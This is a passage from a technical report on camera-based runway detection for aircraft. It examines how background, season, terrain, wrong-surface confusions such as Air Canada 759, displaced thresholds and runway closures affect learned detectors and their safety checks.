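Networks also mix in the background automatically, because each stage combines neighboring parts of the picture. The numbers that describe the runway in the last stages therefore also depend on the ground around it. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, measured this effect on everyday photographs. They had ten networks match a pictured object, such as a bench, to others of its kind in a large collection, then painted everything outside the object gray and repeated the search. The networks kept 80% of their accuracy on average for the largest third of objects, but only 20% for the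 smallest third. Part of that loss may come from the gray paint itself, because the failed searches tended to match pictures with plain backgrounds.

From 3,000 meters away, a runway covers a few hundred of the million pixels in a LARD 2.0 picture, so a detector probably needs the surroundings most at the start of an approach. In an unfamiliar landscape, the first sign of trouble may be that it finds the runway late.

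### Changing the background and keeping the object

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) pasted everyday objects into new natural scenes and tested five detectors on the resulting images. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. A detector from the YOLO family, which Bougacha and colleagues also used for LARD 2.0, missed 159% more objects, but its average precision fell by only about 7%. With the same increase, a detector that originally missed 3% of objects would miss almost 8%. A good mean average precision (mAP) at unfamiliar airports could hide a similar rise in missed runways.

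Other detectors depend much less on the background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a test in which researchers moved seals from 44 pictures, where a detector had found them, into 15 other settings. The detector missed only 42 of the 660 relocated seals (6.4%). It missed 32% on beaches, 18% on rocks and 16% in winter scenes, but almost none in deserts or cities. Beaches and deserts are both sandy, so a general landscape label such as "sandy" did not predict where the detector would fail. An approval that excluded "sandy surroundings" might have the same weakness.

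Swapping the background leaves the object's own pixels unchanged, so it can prove that a network's result depends on something outside the object. It cannot show how often real places cause errors, because a pasted object keeps its old lighting and may have visible seams. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore also sorted unedited photographs by how usual each object's surroundings were, and found that the problem occurred in those photographs too.

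Neither study used runways, but LARD 2.0 labels the runway corners, so a developer could cut out each runway and place it in sand, snow or forest. The same pictures could also help in training, since detectors trained on altered backgrounds in *ContextShift* did better on both altered and original pictures.

The closest evidence for runways comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), in which Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues trained a network to find runway corners in LARD 2.0 images and broke its internal signals into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in images from four sources, and as style if it was more common in some sources than others. Content patterns, such as pavement edges, threshold markings and horizon lines, carried 82% of the weight in the final calculation.

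This is evidence that the network does not depend mainly on one simulator's textures. It is only weak evidence about landscape, because all four sources show the same airports. A forest beside a runway appears in all of them, so a pattern that responds to the forest could count as content.

### How the ground sets the detection range

Haze reduces the difference in brightness between a runway and the ground beside it. Let *d* be that difference close up, in percentage points of reflected light, and *d*₀ the smallest difference the detector can use. In visibility *V*, the detector can find the runway from a distance of about

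*Z* = (*V*/3) × ln(*d*/*d*₀)

The table assumes that *d*₀ is 2 points and *V* is 4 km, the minimum for Daedalean's system. The ground values are typical assumptions for visible light.

| Ground | Old asphalt (12%) | Old concrete (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Green grass (8%) | 0.9 km, runway brighter | 2.9 km, runway brighter |
| Dry grass (20%) | 1.8 km, runway darker | 1.2 km, runway brighter |
| Dark plowed soil (10%) | Almost none | 2.7 km, runway brighter |
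| Desert sand (35%) | 3.3 km, runway darker | 2.1 km, runway darker |
| Fresh snow (85%) | Over 4 km, runway darker | Over 4 km, runway darker |

Real detectors also use color, paint and edges, so the distances are useful only for comparison. The concrete runway's range falls by more than half when the grass dries out. The asphalt runway changes from brighter than its surroundings to darker, which could cause errors in a network that had learned to detect runways as bright strips on dark ground.

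Deserts may therefore be difficult for reasons other than low contrast. A network trained on green surroundings has never had to find a dark runway on pale ground, and blown sand can cover the runway's edges.

### Coasts, cities, forests and mountains

On a coast, dark water can make the pavement stand out, unless the sun's reflection makes the water brighter than the runway. The sea also gives a clear horizon, which a network may learn to rely on. In cities, streets, roofs and parking lots clutter the image with straight edges, and tall buildings hide the horizon.

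Trees can hide part of the runway. From 3,000 meters out on a three-degree approach, a 15-meter tree in line with the runway hides the near end if it is within about 260 meters of the threshold. Airports with airline service normally keep that area clear, so this is mainly a problem at small airfields. According to *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), hidden corners can make a system that relies only on corners fail completely. The paper's network finds the runway's lines, which can remain usable when trees cover their ends, but the study did not test whether this improves the calculated position. The LARD limits avoid the problem because they require the whole runway to be in view.

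Hidden corners may also explain part of the gap between the median and mean errors of the network that Valentin and colleagues trained. On test images, its median corner error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean was 4.4. They attribute the difference to images where something blocks much of the runway or part of it is outside the picture.

Mountains can create a false horizon. If a ridge 10 km ahead rises 300 meters above the aircraft, its top is 1.7 degrees above the true horizon. A network that used the skyline to place the vanishing point would then estimate a three-degree approach path as 4.7 degrees, and an autopilot that tried to correct the apparently steep path would fly too low. Inertial sensors accurate to one degree could reveal the error.

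Airports surrounded by high ground probably also have fewer images in LARD 2.0 than airports on plains. Some of the dataset's random camera positions fell inside hillsides, where no aircraft could fly, and Bougacha and colleagues discarded the images from those positions.

### Sloping and featureless ground

Terrain gives pilots false height cues too. FAA's *Medical Facts for Pilots* (2015) warns that rising ground can make an aircraft seem higher than it is, so a pilot who does not recognize the illusion flies too low. Water, darkness and snow-covered ground have the same effect, according to FAA's *AIM* (2023). An FAA brochure describes a particularly dangerous case, an unlit approach at night with city lights or rising ground beyond the runway. A briefing on the aviation safety website SKYbrary reports that disorientation or visual illusion helped cause 21% of 76 approach and landing accidents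 and serious incidents.

Pilots learn to expect these illusions, to inspect an unfamiliar airport from the air and to follow a glide slope or VASI lights where they can. This training works partly because people share the same illusions, whereas a network's errors depend on its training data and may change when developers retrain it.

A network that estimates distance directly, as Acubed's does, could have a similar weakness if it judges height from the size of trees and fields. Suppose a runway is on a plateau 60 meters above a valley. An aircraft 113 meters above the runway would be 173 meters above the valley floor. Trees in the valley would look as small as they do from 173 meters over flat land, so the network could overestimate the aircraft's height above the runway by about half. Daedalean's formula avoids this error because it uses the runway's edges and width.

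### One airport through the year

The effects of the surroundings can also change with the season at a single airport. A field beside the runway may be green in May, yellow in July, bare soil in October and white in January. In late summer, a harvested field can look like a pale rectangle with sharp edges.

The sun's height also changes with the season. At 60 degrees north, about the latitude of Oslo, the midday sun is 53 degrees above the horizon in late June and less than 7 degrees in late December. A 15-meter tree casts an 11-meter shadow at noon in June and a 130-meter shadow in December, long enough to cross a runway edge that is in full sun all summer. The midday sun is above Daedalean's 5-degree limit on both dates.

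Snow can make a runway easier to detect but harder to measure. A dark, plowed runway should be easy to find between white banks, but the network may measure the cleared strip instead of the full width of the runway. If crews clear only 40 meters of a 45-meter runway, every distance and height calculated from its width will be 12.5% too large. The banks can also cover the side stripes and edge lights that would have shown the mistake.

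Snow also makes the camera's exposure harder to set. Daedalean's extractor must work on pictures with a brightness between 30 and 140, a range of less than five to one. In the same light, fresh snow is about ten times as bright as green grass, so no single exposure would suit both. If the camera shortens its exposure until snow records as 140, old asphalt records as only about 20, and faint details on the runway may disappear.

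A study of a ground vehicle supports the distinction between open snow and cleared pavement. *One year in a forest* (2026) compares summer and winter recordings from a vehicle in a subarctic forest, where three camera-based methods estimated how far the vehicle had moved. Flat, featureless snow was the main source of error in the distance estimates, and errors were smaller on plowed roads.

A summer flight campaign cannot reveal a problem that occurs only in winter. Suppose a network fails at an airport only when snow covers the ground, which happens on 60 days a year. Two hundred approaches in July would never expose the failure, but 17 test days picked at random through the year would have a 95% chance of including at least one day with snow on the ground. A developer could use fewer test days by planning a visit for each condition, such as green fields, dry fields, bare soil and snow.

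Simulation could replace some of these visits. Satellite pictures show an airport only as it looked on the day they were taken, whereas the flight simulators used for LARD 2.0, the main public dataset, can change the season. Bougacha and colleagues left seasonal variation for future work.

### Recognizing the ground in other regions

An aircraft that cannot reach a runway needs information about the terrain below. Segmentation networks can distinguish forest, water, crops and other types of land cover. Researchers have tested how well these networks transfer between regions much more thoroughly than they have tested runway detectors.

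*A large-scale climate-aware satellite image dataset for domain adaptive land-cover semantic segmentation* (2026) reports results for one network design trained on overhead images of each continent and tested on all six. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over ground types.

| Tested in | Trained there | Best other continent | Worst other continent |
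|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 49.5 | 35.9 (Asia) | 26.8 (Europe) |
| Asia | 52.4 | 37.9 (Europe) | 35.1 (Oceania) |
| Europe | 53.1 | 39.2 (North America) | 27.5 (Africa) |
| North America | 54.5 | 40.5 (Europe) | 31.8 (Africa) |
| Oceania | 55.9 | 51.2 (Europe) | 35.6 (Africa) |
| South America | 51.9 | 39.5 (North America) | 31.3 (Oceania) |

The average score falls from 53 on the training continent to 36 elsewhere, but the drop varies greatly. The network trained on Europe scored less than 5 points below the locally trained network in Oceania, but almost 23 points below the locally trained network in Africa. Testing a network on only one other continent could therefore give a very misleading idea of how well it transfers.

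Performance can also drop when a network moves between cities in the same country. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) studies a narrower task, marking shadows in aerial images of three US cities. Leaving the test city out of training lowered scores by 3.5 to 7.8 points, depending on the network. Existing methods for adapting a network to a new place helped in some cases and failed badly in others.

Some of the difficulty comes from regional differences in how common each type of ground is. In *BELDE* (2026), networks trained on European images all did worse in two other regions, where the best F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were 58% and 66%. The European images were 35% trees and 26% crops, compared with 59% trees and 17% crops in one of the other regions.

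The choice of input can reduce how much a network's performance drops in a new region. In *EarthScape* (2025), a network that maps surface geology scored 0.486 in its home region and 0.356 in a new one when its input was raw elevation. With inputs that describe the shape of the terrain at several scales, its score fell less, from 0.485 to 0.406, probably because a hillside can have the same shape at any elevation.

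For emergency landings, the most dangerous mistake is to label unsafe ground as safe, and a score averaged over ground types may hide it. In *VisLanding*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a drone system on pictures of fields and forests and tested it on 400 urban pictures. Their network also estimates distance and the tilt of each surface, and they report that it transferred better than the alternatives they tried. But the training labels defined safe ground as flat and clear, while the test labels defined it by type, such as grass or paving. Some of the errors on the urban pictures may therefore come from the change of definition.

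*A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (2026) also reports significant trouble with unfamiliar images. The framework adds ordinary map data and uses segmentation only to propose landing sites, which a language model then checks. Map data can rule out a lake that looks like a meadow, but it doesn't show very recent obstacles, such as a fence built last month.

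### Fixing a position from stored pictures

An aircraft can also estimate its position by comparing a camera image of the ground with stored aerial or satellite images. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (2025) describes the usual method, which finds the most similar stored image, matches points between the two pictures and calculates the camera's position from the matches. This method could supply the rough position that a map check needs when satellite navigation fails.

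*SatFix* (2026) reports a median position error of 46 meters over 45,306 drone pictures. A sideways error of that size would move the expected runway by about 14 pixels in a LARD 2.0 picture taken from 3,000 meters away, about as much as a one-degree heading error. That would be accurate enough to narrow the search for a runway, but about a third of the positions were wrong by more than 100 meters, so the system would need to recognize bad positions or combine several pictures.

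These methods depend on the landscape as much as runway detectors do. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) found larger errors around tall buildings, in areas with little texture, and where different places look alike. Seasonal differences between the camera image and the stored image also affected the results.

*VISTA* (2025) tested the effect of season by comparing flights along the same route in summer, winter and early spring. The standard methods did much worse the more the seasons differed, and the researchers had to leave out the stretches over water when scoring them. VISTA, which builds its map from segmented objects, stayed consistent across the seasons even with those stretches included. An operator using one of the standard methods would probably need a separate set of stored images for each season.

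## Taxiways, roads and parallel runways mistaken for the landing runway

A network that handles an airport's paint, lights and scenery can still guide an aircraft to the wrong pavement. Pilots make the same mistake, called a wrong-surface landing, about five times a week in the United States. The term covers landings, and approaches that nearly end in one, on a taxiway, a road, the wrong runway or even at the wrong airport.

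### Air Canada 759

Shortly before midnight on July 7, 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people on board approached San Francisco. Controllers had cleared it to land on runway 28R, the right-hand of two parallel runways. The crew instead lined up with taxiway C, to the right of 28R, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The A320 flew over the first two and descended to about 60 feet before climbing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) estimated that it missed one of the airliners by 10 to 20 feet (3 to 6 meters), according to KQED's *NTSB Faults Air Canada Pilots for Last Year's Near Disaster at SFO* (2018).

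The airport had closed the left-hand runway, 28L, about two hours earlier and turned off its lights. A flashing X marked its near end. The pilots expected two lit runways side by side, so they mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R. Construction lights on the closed runway added to the confusion. *Video shows how close Air Canada came to disaster* (Creedy, 2018) reports that a crew arriving about four minutes earlier also had trouble with the construction lights. Taxiway lights differ in color from runway lights, but this did not alert the pilots in time.

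The NTSB named the crew's lack of awareness as the probable cause. Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident* explains that the pilots had received a notice of the runway closure, but it was presented in a way that did not make its importance clear. Fatigue also contributed. Air Canada blamed the lighting and the construction, according to ABC7 News' *Air Canada issues new report on dramatic near miss at SFO* (2018). Both explanations can be true, because the lights that night matched the layout the crew expected but were shifted one strip to the right.

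Several checks failed to correct the mistake. The crew had not set up the ILS, which would have shown that the aircraft was off to one side. When the pilots saw lights ahead and asked the tower about them, the controller correctly replied that nobody else was on 28R. Fortune (2017) credited a controller with catching the error, but a pilot waiting on the taxiway spoke up first. The A320 was already climbing when the controller ordered it to climb.

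### How often pilots choose the wrong surface

In the latest detailed count, GAJSC, a safety committee of US government and industry, reported 1,641 wrong-surface approaches and landings from October 2016 through December 2022. General aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, accounted for 83% of them. US control towers handle roughly 25 million landings a year, so this is about one event per 100,000 landings.

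Many of these events end harmlessly. An earlier FAA count found 596 events, including takeoffs, in fiscal years 2016 to 2018. Pilots completed the landing or takeoff in about half of them, and in the rest somebody noticed the mistake in time, according to EAA's *Finding a Solution to Wrong-Surface Runway Events* (2018).

Some pilots have landed at the wrong airport. In 2013, a Boeing 747 freighter bound for McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas landed at nearby Jabara. In 2014, a Southwest Boeing 737 bound for Branson, Missouri, landed at a smaller airport with a runway about half as long. In 2016, a Delta A320 bound for Rapid City, South Dakota, landed at Ellsworth Air Force Base. In all three cases, the runway they landed on pointed in nearly the same direction as the intended one.

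Parallel runways are the most common airport feature in these events. According to 2018 FAA figures cited by Flight Safety Australia, about 75% of events involved them and 89% happened in daylight. The second figure shows that good light does not prevent these mistakes, but not that daylight increases the risk, because most private flying takes place in daylight. NBAA also identifies offset runways, construction and unusual lighting as factors.

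More recent statistics are available for runway incursions. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports more than 1,600 in the US that year. An incursion is the incorrect presence of any aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway's protected area, so the total includes landings on the wrong runway but not landings on a taxiway.

The FAA also maps airport layouts that tend to confuse pilots. *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* (Healey, Debban and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of about 520 airports with control towers. It lists more than 7,500 places with features such as two thresholds close together or a wide expanse of pavement beside a runway. The program mainly addresses mistakes on the ground, but a developer could use the database to choose difficult airports for testing a runway detector.

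### What detectors have mistaken for the runway

Daedalean's system is required not to mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a runway. The requirements leave the choice between parallel runways to the pilot or another system.

Because of this choice, the system withheld guidance on two approaches to runway 12L at Vero Beach. The parallel runway, 12R, came into view first, and it is more than twice as long as 12L and 9 meters wider. GAJSC warns pilots of a similar risk at airports with offset parallel runways, where the more visually dominant runway is tempting even when it is the wrong one.

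The system briefly tracked a river as a runway. Two bridges across the river resembled the runway's two ends. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections in the flight tests mostly to a lack of data and to a deliberate setting that made missed runways less likely but false detections more likely.

The tracking software removes random errors much better than it removes look-alikes. Suppose the network reports a false runway in a share *p* of pictures, at random places. The tracker accepts an object after *n* detections in a row within a region that covers a share *A* of the picture. The probability that chance alone produces a false track there is at most

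(*A* × *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, *A* at 1% and *n* at 5, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. But a river stays where the tracker predicts it will be, and a network that mistakes it for a runway in one picture will probably do so in the next. At six pictures a second, five detections take less than a second.

The LARD 2.0 benchmark shows how hard it is to train a detector to ignore a neighboring runway. The main detector, trained to find only runways within the operating limits, still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways just outside those limits. Bougacha and colleagues also report that it drew 80,002 boxes in pictures with 61,788 labeled runways, so at least 18,000 boxes were duplicates or marked something else. Most of these extra boxes probably had low confidence, given the detector's high average precision. The results do not show how many were on taxiways.

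The benchmark does not test whether a detector can pick the assigned runway. If an aircraft is lined up with one runway and another lies 230 meters to the side, both are within the three-degree sideways limit when the aircraft is more than about 4,400 meters away. At those distances, a detector can get a full score by finding both runways.

The main network in the Carnegie Mellon University student project had a precision of 0.93, so about 7% of its detections were false. Most of these false detections occurred when the runway was extremely far away or when the network detected another runway at the same airport. A second network also marked control towers as runways.

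### Why the layout matters

Matching detections against a runway database removes false detections except those near a real runway, so the remaining risk depends on what else is near the runway. An airport with one runway and no parallel taxiway has few surfaces that could be mistaken for the landing runway, while San Francisco has several.

Some runways are no wider than a taxiway. Taxiways for large jets are commonly about 23 meters wide, the same as runway 12L at Vero Beach. Taxiways have yellow centerlines and no threshold stripes, but Daedalean's limits allow runway markings of any color that contrasts with the surface. A network trained within those limits may learn to ignore marking color, one of the clearest differences between runways and taxiways.

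A highway can be as wide as a runway, since two lanes in each direction with full shoulders add up to about 23 meters of pavement. If the highway is in line with the runway, checking sideways position will not rule it out. If a straight stretch begins 1,000 meters before the threshold and an aircraft approaches on a three-degree path, the near end of that stretch appears only 1.2 degrees below the threshold from two nautical miles out. A one-degree pitch error could hide most of that difference. From one nautical mile, the gap is 4.1 degrees and much easier to detect.

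### How much error would swap two parallel strips

For two parallel strips a distance *s* apart, seen from a distance *Z* before their thresholds, the difference in direction is about

arctan(*s*/*Z*)

Suppose the software uses a map to predict where the assigned runway should appear, then takes the nearest detection. It may choose the wrong strip if its errors add up to more than half the spacing. With a position error *e* and a heading error *a*, that happens when

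*e* + *Z* tan *a* > *s*/2

The last column of the table assumes a position error of 10 meters and a heading error of one degree. The column before it assumes a perfect position.

| Spacing | Difference in direction at 2 nautical miles | At 1 nautical mile | Heading error that swaps them at 2 nautical miles | No swap possible within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, a taxiway at a small airfield | 0.8° | 1.5° | 0.4° | 860 m |
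| 75 m | 1.2° | 2.3° | 0.6° | 1,600 m |
| 150 m, roughly 28R and taxiway C | 2.3° | 4.6° | 1.2° | 3,700 m |
| 230 m, runways 28L and 28R | 3.6° | 7.1° | 1.8° | 6,000 m |

With a perfect heading, it would take a 75-meter position error to confuse runway 28R with taxiway C. Satellite navigation errors are normally much smaller than that, so at long range a heading error is more likely to cause the confusion.

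If the detector finds both strips, a heading error matters less because it shifts them together and doesn't change their order. But counting from the left fails if one strip is missing, which is the mistake the Air Canada crew made. Measuring the gap between the strips would help. In a LARD 2.0 picture taken from one nautical mile, the two San Francisco runways are 110 pixels apart, while 28R and the taxiway are about 72 pixels apart.

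The slant of the strip in the picture gives an even better check. For a level camera at height *h*, a distance *y* to one side of a runway's centerline, the centerline leans from the vertical by

arctan(*y*/*h*)

From an aircraft lined up with taxiway C, two nautical miles out and 210 meters up, the taxiway would appear upright and runway 28R would appear to lean by about 36 degrees. If satellite positioning places the aircraft 150 meters to the right of 28R, a strip that appears upright cannot be 28R.

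Heading errors hardly affect this slant, but bank errors do. If the bank angle and the measured slant were off by a combined three degrees, the sideways position would be off by 11 meters. Adding 10 meters of error in the satellite position gives 21 meters, so the check could separate strips more than 42 meters apart. The nearest-detection method would need the strips to be about 150 meters apart when viewed from the same distance. A parameter-based approval could use this calculation to set a minimum spacing, because airport charts show where the runways and taxiways are.

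### Defenses and their weak points

A pilot can select the runway on the display, but may select the wrong one. Balduzzi and colleagues rate a false detection as a minor hazard when a pilot is present, because the crew can compare a small picture of the detected object with the actual runway. However, two pilots at San Francisco mistook the taxiway for the runway while looking directly at it. That happened at night, and the hazard rating assumes clear daylight, but the FAA's figures suggest that pilots make similar mistakes by day.

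A flight plan specifies the runway in advance, so the choice does not depend on what the pilot sees. The plan can be out of date if controllers change the runway late and nobody enters the change. GAJSC found that changes to an expected clearance contribute to wrong-surface events among human crews. The software must also identify which strip in the image is the specified runway.

This step needs more attention in a system without a pilot. Balduzzi and colleagues' hazard table for full autonomy covers the loss of runway detection but has no entry for detecting the wrong object. They assign detection to design assurance level D, the second lowest, and guidance and monitoring to level A. Yet if the system locks onto a taxiway, accurate guidance can still lead the aircraft there. They included the autonomous case only as an example, so a full assessment would have to decide which component must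 prevent this error.

Matching the detection to a map is the strongest defense while the aircraft's calculated position is accurate. It would easily prevent landings at the wrong airport, since the airports in the three cases were miles apart. A false satellite signal can defeat it. If the signal shifted the calculated position 150 meters sideways, taxiway C could match the stored position of 28R.

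The number painted on the runway would provide a check that does not depend on satellites, but it becomes readable late. If software needs a number to be ten pixels tall, then with the LARD 2.0 camera it could read an 18-meter American number from about 200 meters before the threshold. A camera with four times as many pixels across the same view would extend that to about 530 meters, or seven seconds before the threshold at 140 knots. That may be early enough to break off a landing, but not to choose a runway at the start of the approach. Parallel runways also share a number, so the software would have to read the letter L, C or R beside it. Neither Daedalean's published scores nor the LARD benchmarks measure how well software reads these markings.

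Some airliners have software that compares the aircraft's satellite position with stored runway data and warns the crew if the aircraft is low and not lined up with any runway. After the San Francisco incident, the NTSB recommended requiring such alerts for airplanes landing at primary airports in some types of controlled airspace, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This requirement would leave out many small airports, although most wrong-surface events involve general aviation. An alert based on satellites and a database can also fail for the same reasons as a map check.

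Ground surveillance works independently of the aircraft's equipment, but only a few dozen large US airports have it. At San Francisco, the A320 disappeared from the controller's display for 12 seconds because it was too far from the course to 28R. The NTSB asked for changes that would let such systems detect an approach to a taxiway, and the FAA has since added this function at large airports. The warning goes to a controller, who must reach the crew by radio. An aircraft without a pilot would need a way to receive the warning and act on it.

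The FAA also stopped allowing visual approaches to San Francisco at night when the adjacent parallel runway is closed, and controllers now assign an ILS or satellite approach instead, KQED reports. When approving a camera system, regulators could require a second source of guidance at airports with similar layouts. But this would help little if satellite navigation failed at an airport without an ILS.

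### What a detector could add

A learned detector needs two inputs besides the image: which runway to use and a position obtained from another source. Developers can reduce the number of taxiways and roads it mistakes for runways by labeling them in the training images and reporting errors on them separately. LARD 2.0 labels only runways, so its scores do not distinguish a false detection on a taxiway from one on an empty field.

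A camera could warn a crew, without relying on satellites or ground radar, that the strip ahead has a yellow centerline, no threshold stripes or another aircraft on it. A warning system should be easier to approve than one that steers, because a false warning usually leads only to an unnecessary climb and another approach.

False warnings could still make the system useless. If ten in a million approaches are to the wrong surface, a camera that catches 90% of them and gives a false warning on one correct approach in 1,000 will produce nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. Pilots would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Sounding a warning only when the satellite position agrees with the camera would remove most of the false ones, but the camera could then no longer warn a crew whose satellite position is wrong.

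## Closures, construction and displaced thresholds

The runway closure that misled the crew of Air Canada 759 had begun only that evening. Airports regularly close, shorten and repaint runways, often for a few nights. A runway where a network did well in tests can therefore look different the next evening, or look the same but be unusable.

### Thresholds partway down the runway

Some runways have a displaced threshold, which lies beyond the start of the pavement, usually to keep landing aircraft clear of obstacles. Aircraft may not touch down on the pavement before it, but they can use that pavement to begin a takeoff or to slow down after landing from the other direction. Under the FAA's *Airport Markings* (2019), a white bar 3 meters wide crosses the runway at the displaced threshold, and white arrows lead up to it. The side stripes continue along the pavement before the bar.

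People can mistake a displaced threshold for the start of the runway. At London Gatwick in 2018, the pilots of a Norwegian Boeing 787 taxied in the dark to a displaced threshold 417 meters past the start of the runway and began their takeoff there, according to FlightGlobal's *Departing Norwegian 787 risked overrun after taxiing*. The plane's nose lifted about 600 meters before the runway's end.

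A network could make the opposite mistake and take the start of the pavement for the threshold. In a LARD 2.0 image taken from one nautical mile away, the white bar is less than a tenth of a pixel tall, and the threshold stripes beyond it are just over one pixel tall. The pavement and its side stripes are much easier to see.

Developers also differ on which point a network should report as the start of the runway. In the FAA study of Daedalean's system, Balduzzi and colleagues define the threshold as the end of the runway closest to the aircraft, which at Gatwick could mean the start of the pavement. Bougacha and colleagues place the runway corners at the base of the threshold stripes, which is 417 meters farther on. Two networks trained on these different labels could therefore disagree by 417 meters even if each scored well against its own.

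Construction can displace a threshold temporarily. When part of a runway closes, the FAA's *AC 150/5370-2G* (2017) calls for a new threshold bar and runway number, with yellow chevrons on the unusable pavement. Workers must cover or remove the old aiming point and the paint before the new threshold, but can leave touchdown-zone bars beyond the new threshold. The FAA may waive some of these requirements at quiet airports, or for changes that last days instead of weeks. Airports can also mark the new threshold with temporary lights, or with boards or cones beside the runway.

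Practice for temporary thresholds varies elsewhere. The Wise Pilot, a pilot-training site, describes a row of white arrowheads across the runway just before a temporary threshold bar. A US military lighting standard, *UFC 3-535-01*, says that displacing a threshold for six months or less does not normally justify moving all the lighting and landing aids. A camera may therefore record a new threshold while some lights, and sometimes paint, still mark the old one.

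### A threshold that moves 300 meters

Suppose an airport moves a threshold 300 meters down the runway but leaves the old stripes visible. A network locks onto the old stripes, and the autopilot flies a three-degree path to a point 311 meters past them, the usual American aiming point. If the threshold has moved by *d* and the descent angle is *θ*, the aircraft is too low by

*d* tan *θ* = 300 × tan 3° ≈ 16 meters

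all the way down, and it is heading for a point 300 meters short of the correct one.

| Position | Actual height | Correct height | Angle up from the correct aiming point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles before the old threshold | 210 m | 226 m | 2.8° |
| 1 nautical mile before it | 113 m | 129 m | 2.6° |
| 0.3 nautical miles before it | 45 m | 61 m | 2.2° |
| Over the old threshold | 16 m | 32 m | 1.5° |
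| Over the new threshold | 0.6 m | 16 m | 0.1° |

An airliner's wheels are several meters below its camera, so without a flare they would hit the ground before the new threshold. A flare started at a height of 15 meters would begin 275 meters before the new threshold, above the closed pavement. It might carry the wheels onto the open part of the runway, but the aircraft would pass very low over any people and vehicles on the closed part.

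Most of the system's checks would miss the error. The runway's long edges have not moved, so the width is right, as is the calculated distance to the old stripes. The outline on the display would fit the old paint exactly. PAPI lights set for the new threshold would all be red by the time the aircraft was 0.3 nautical miles away, but if the airport had left the PAPI lit in its old position, it would show the aircraft on the correct path. The FAA requires airports to disable, cover or modify visual aids that no longer serve their purpose.

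A check against an up-to-date map would detect an approach to the old threshold, but only late if it compared positions in the image. From one nautical mile, the old and new thresholds are about 8 pixels apart, and a one-degree pitch error would move either by 15 pixels. The gap exceeds 15 pixels only within about 900 meters of the old threshold. Comparing the camera's distance estimate with the satellite-based distance would reveal the 300-meter difference much earlier. If the map still had the old threshold, however, the camera and satellite positions would agree, and the wrong approach would look safe.

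An error in the other direction makes an aircraft land too far down the runway. Two Virgin Australia crews made this error at Darwin in September 2021, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Reduced landing distance available involving Boeing 737 aircraft VH-YIS and VH-YFC* (2023). Construction had displaced the threshold at one end of the runway, and the crews thought it was the end they were approaching, so they flew a procedure designed for a threshold 723 meters farther on.

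The formula gives a height difference of 38 meters for that displacement, and the two published procedures differ by 130 feet (40 meters) at the start of the final descent. The first aircraft touched down 1,153 meters along the runway and the second 932 meters, instead of about 300. Because the far end was closed, the first aircraft had only about 1,500 meters left to stop.

### Two takeoffs in Melbourne, Australia

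In September 2023, Melbourne's main airport closed the northern part of its longest runway from 10:35 p.m. to 4:35 a.m. on work nights so crews could install lights. This shortened runway 34 from 3,657 to 2,089 meters, and the airport restored the full length each morning. About 40 aircraft landed and 30 took off during those hours.

The ATSB's *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025) describes two aircraft that lifted off beyond the temporary end of a shortened runway. On September 7, the crew of a Malaysia Airlines A330 calculated their takeoff for the full runway and chose reduced thrust. The aircraft left the ground past the temporary end and crossed the edge of the works at a height of about 7 meters. Eleven days later, a Bamboo Airways 787 did the same at about 4.5 meters. People were working there both times, and one said that a vehicle "shook violently". Nobody was physically injured.

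Both crews had a written notice of the shortened runway and had listened to recorded airport information that mentioned it. After the first takeoff, the airport sent a warning to airlines, and Bamboo acknowledged it five days before its own aircraft overran. The airport had also asked that controllers say the runway was shortened when clearing aircraft for takeoff. Airservices Australia, which runs air traffic control, declined because the wording was not standard. US controllers have used the word "shortened" in these clearances since 2011.

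The crews had little chance of seeing that the runway had been shortened. Six temporary red lights marked the new end, more than 2 kilometers away, and the sign that normally showed the runway's length was covered but not replaced. The ATSB calls the view "almost identical to that of a normal runway". A cockpit camera would have captured little more evidence of the change. ICAO has since introduced orange signs that show the temporary length, but they are for crews about to take off and don't help a camera on approach.

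The works displaced the threshold by 1,568 meters for aircraft landing in the opposite direction, on runway 16. A network that detected the normal threshold instead of the displaced one would have put an aircraft on a three-degree path 82 meters too low and brought it down in the works area.

### Crosses and runways used as taxiways

In the United States, airports mark a fully closed runway with a yellow X. For a permanent closure, the FAA requires an X at each end and every 300 meters between, and workers must remove the threshold stripes, number and touchdown-zone bars. For a temporary closure, the X goes at each end, on or near the number. Under the US military manual *TM 5-823-4*, the other markings stay on a temporarily closed runway, so by day it looks open except for the Xs. The color of the X also varies between countries, since ICAO's rules have long specified white on runways.

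A flat cross is hard to see from an approaching aircraft. If it is 18 meters long, like an American runway number, it is about half a pixel tall in a LARD 2.0 picture from one nautical mile away and two pixels tall from 0.3 nautical miles. The FAA prefers a lighted X for temporary closures. If the X stood 6 meters tall, it would be about 3 pixels tall at one nautical mile and 10 at 0.3, so a network would be more likely to recognize it. But US airports do not put an X on a runway that is only partly closed or has a displaced threshold, so the absence of an X does not mean the whole runway is usable.

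Airports sometimes let aircraft taxi on a closed runway, which then has yellow taxiway markings as well as white runway markings. The FAA advises against this because it can confuse pilots. The worst accident of this kind happened near Taipei in October 2000, when a Singapore Airlines 747 tried to take off from runway 05R, which was partly closed for construction and open only for taxiing. The aircraft hit construction equipment, and 83 of the 179 people on board died.

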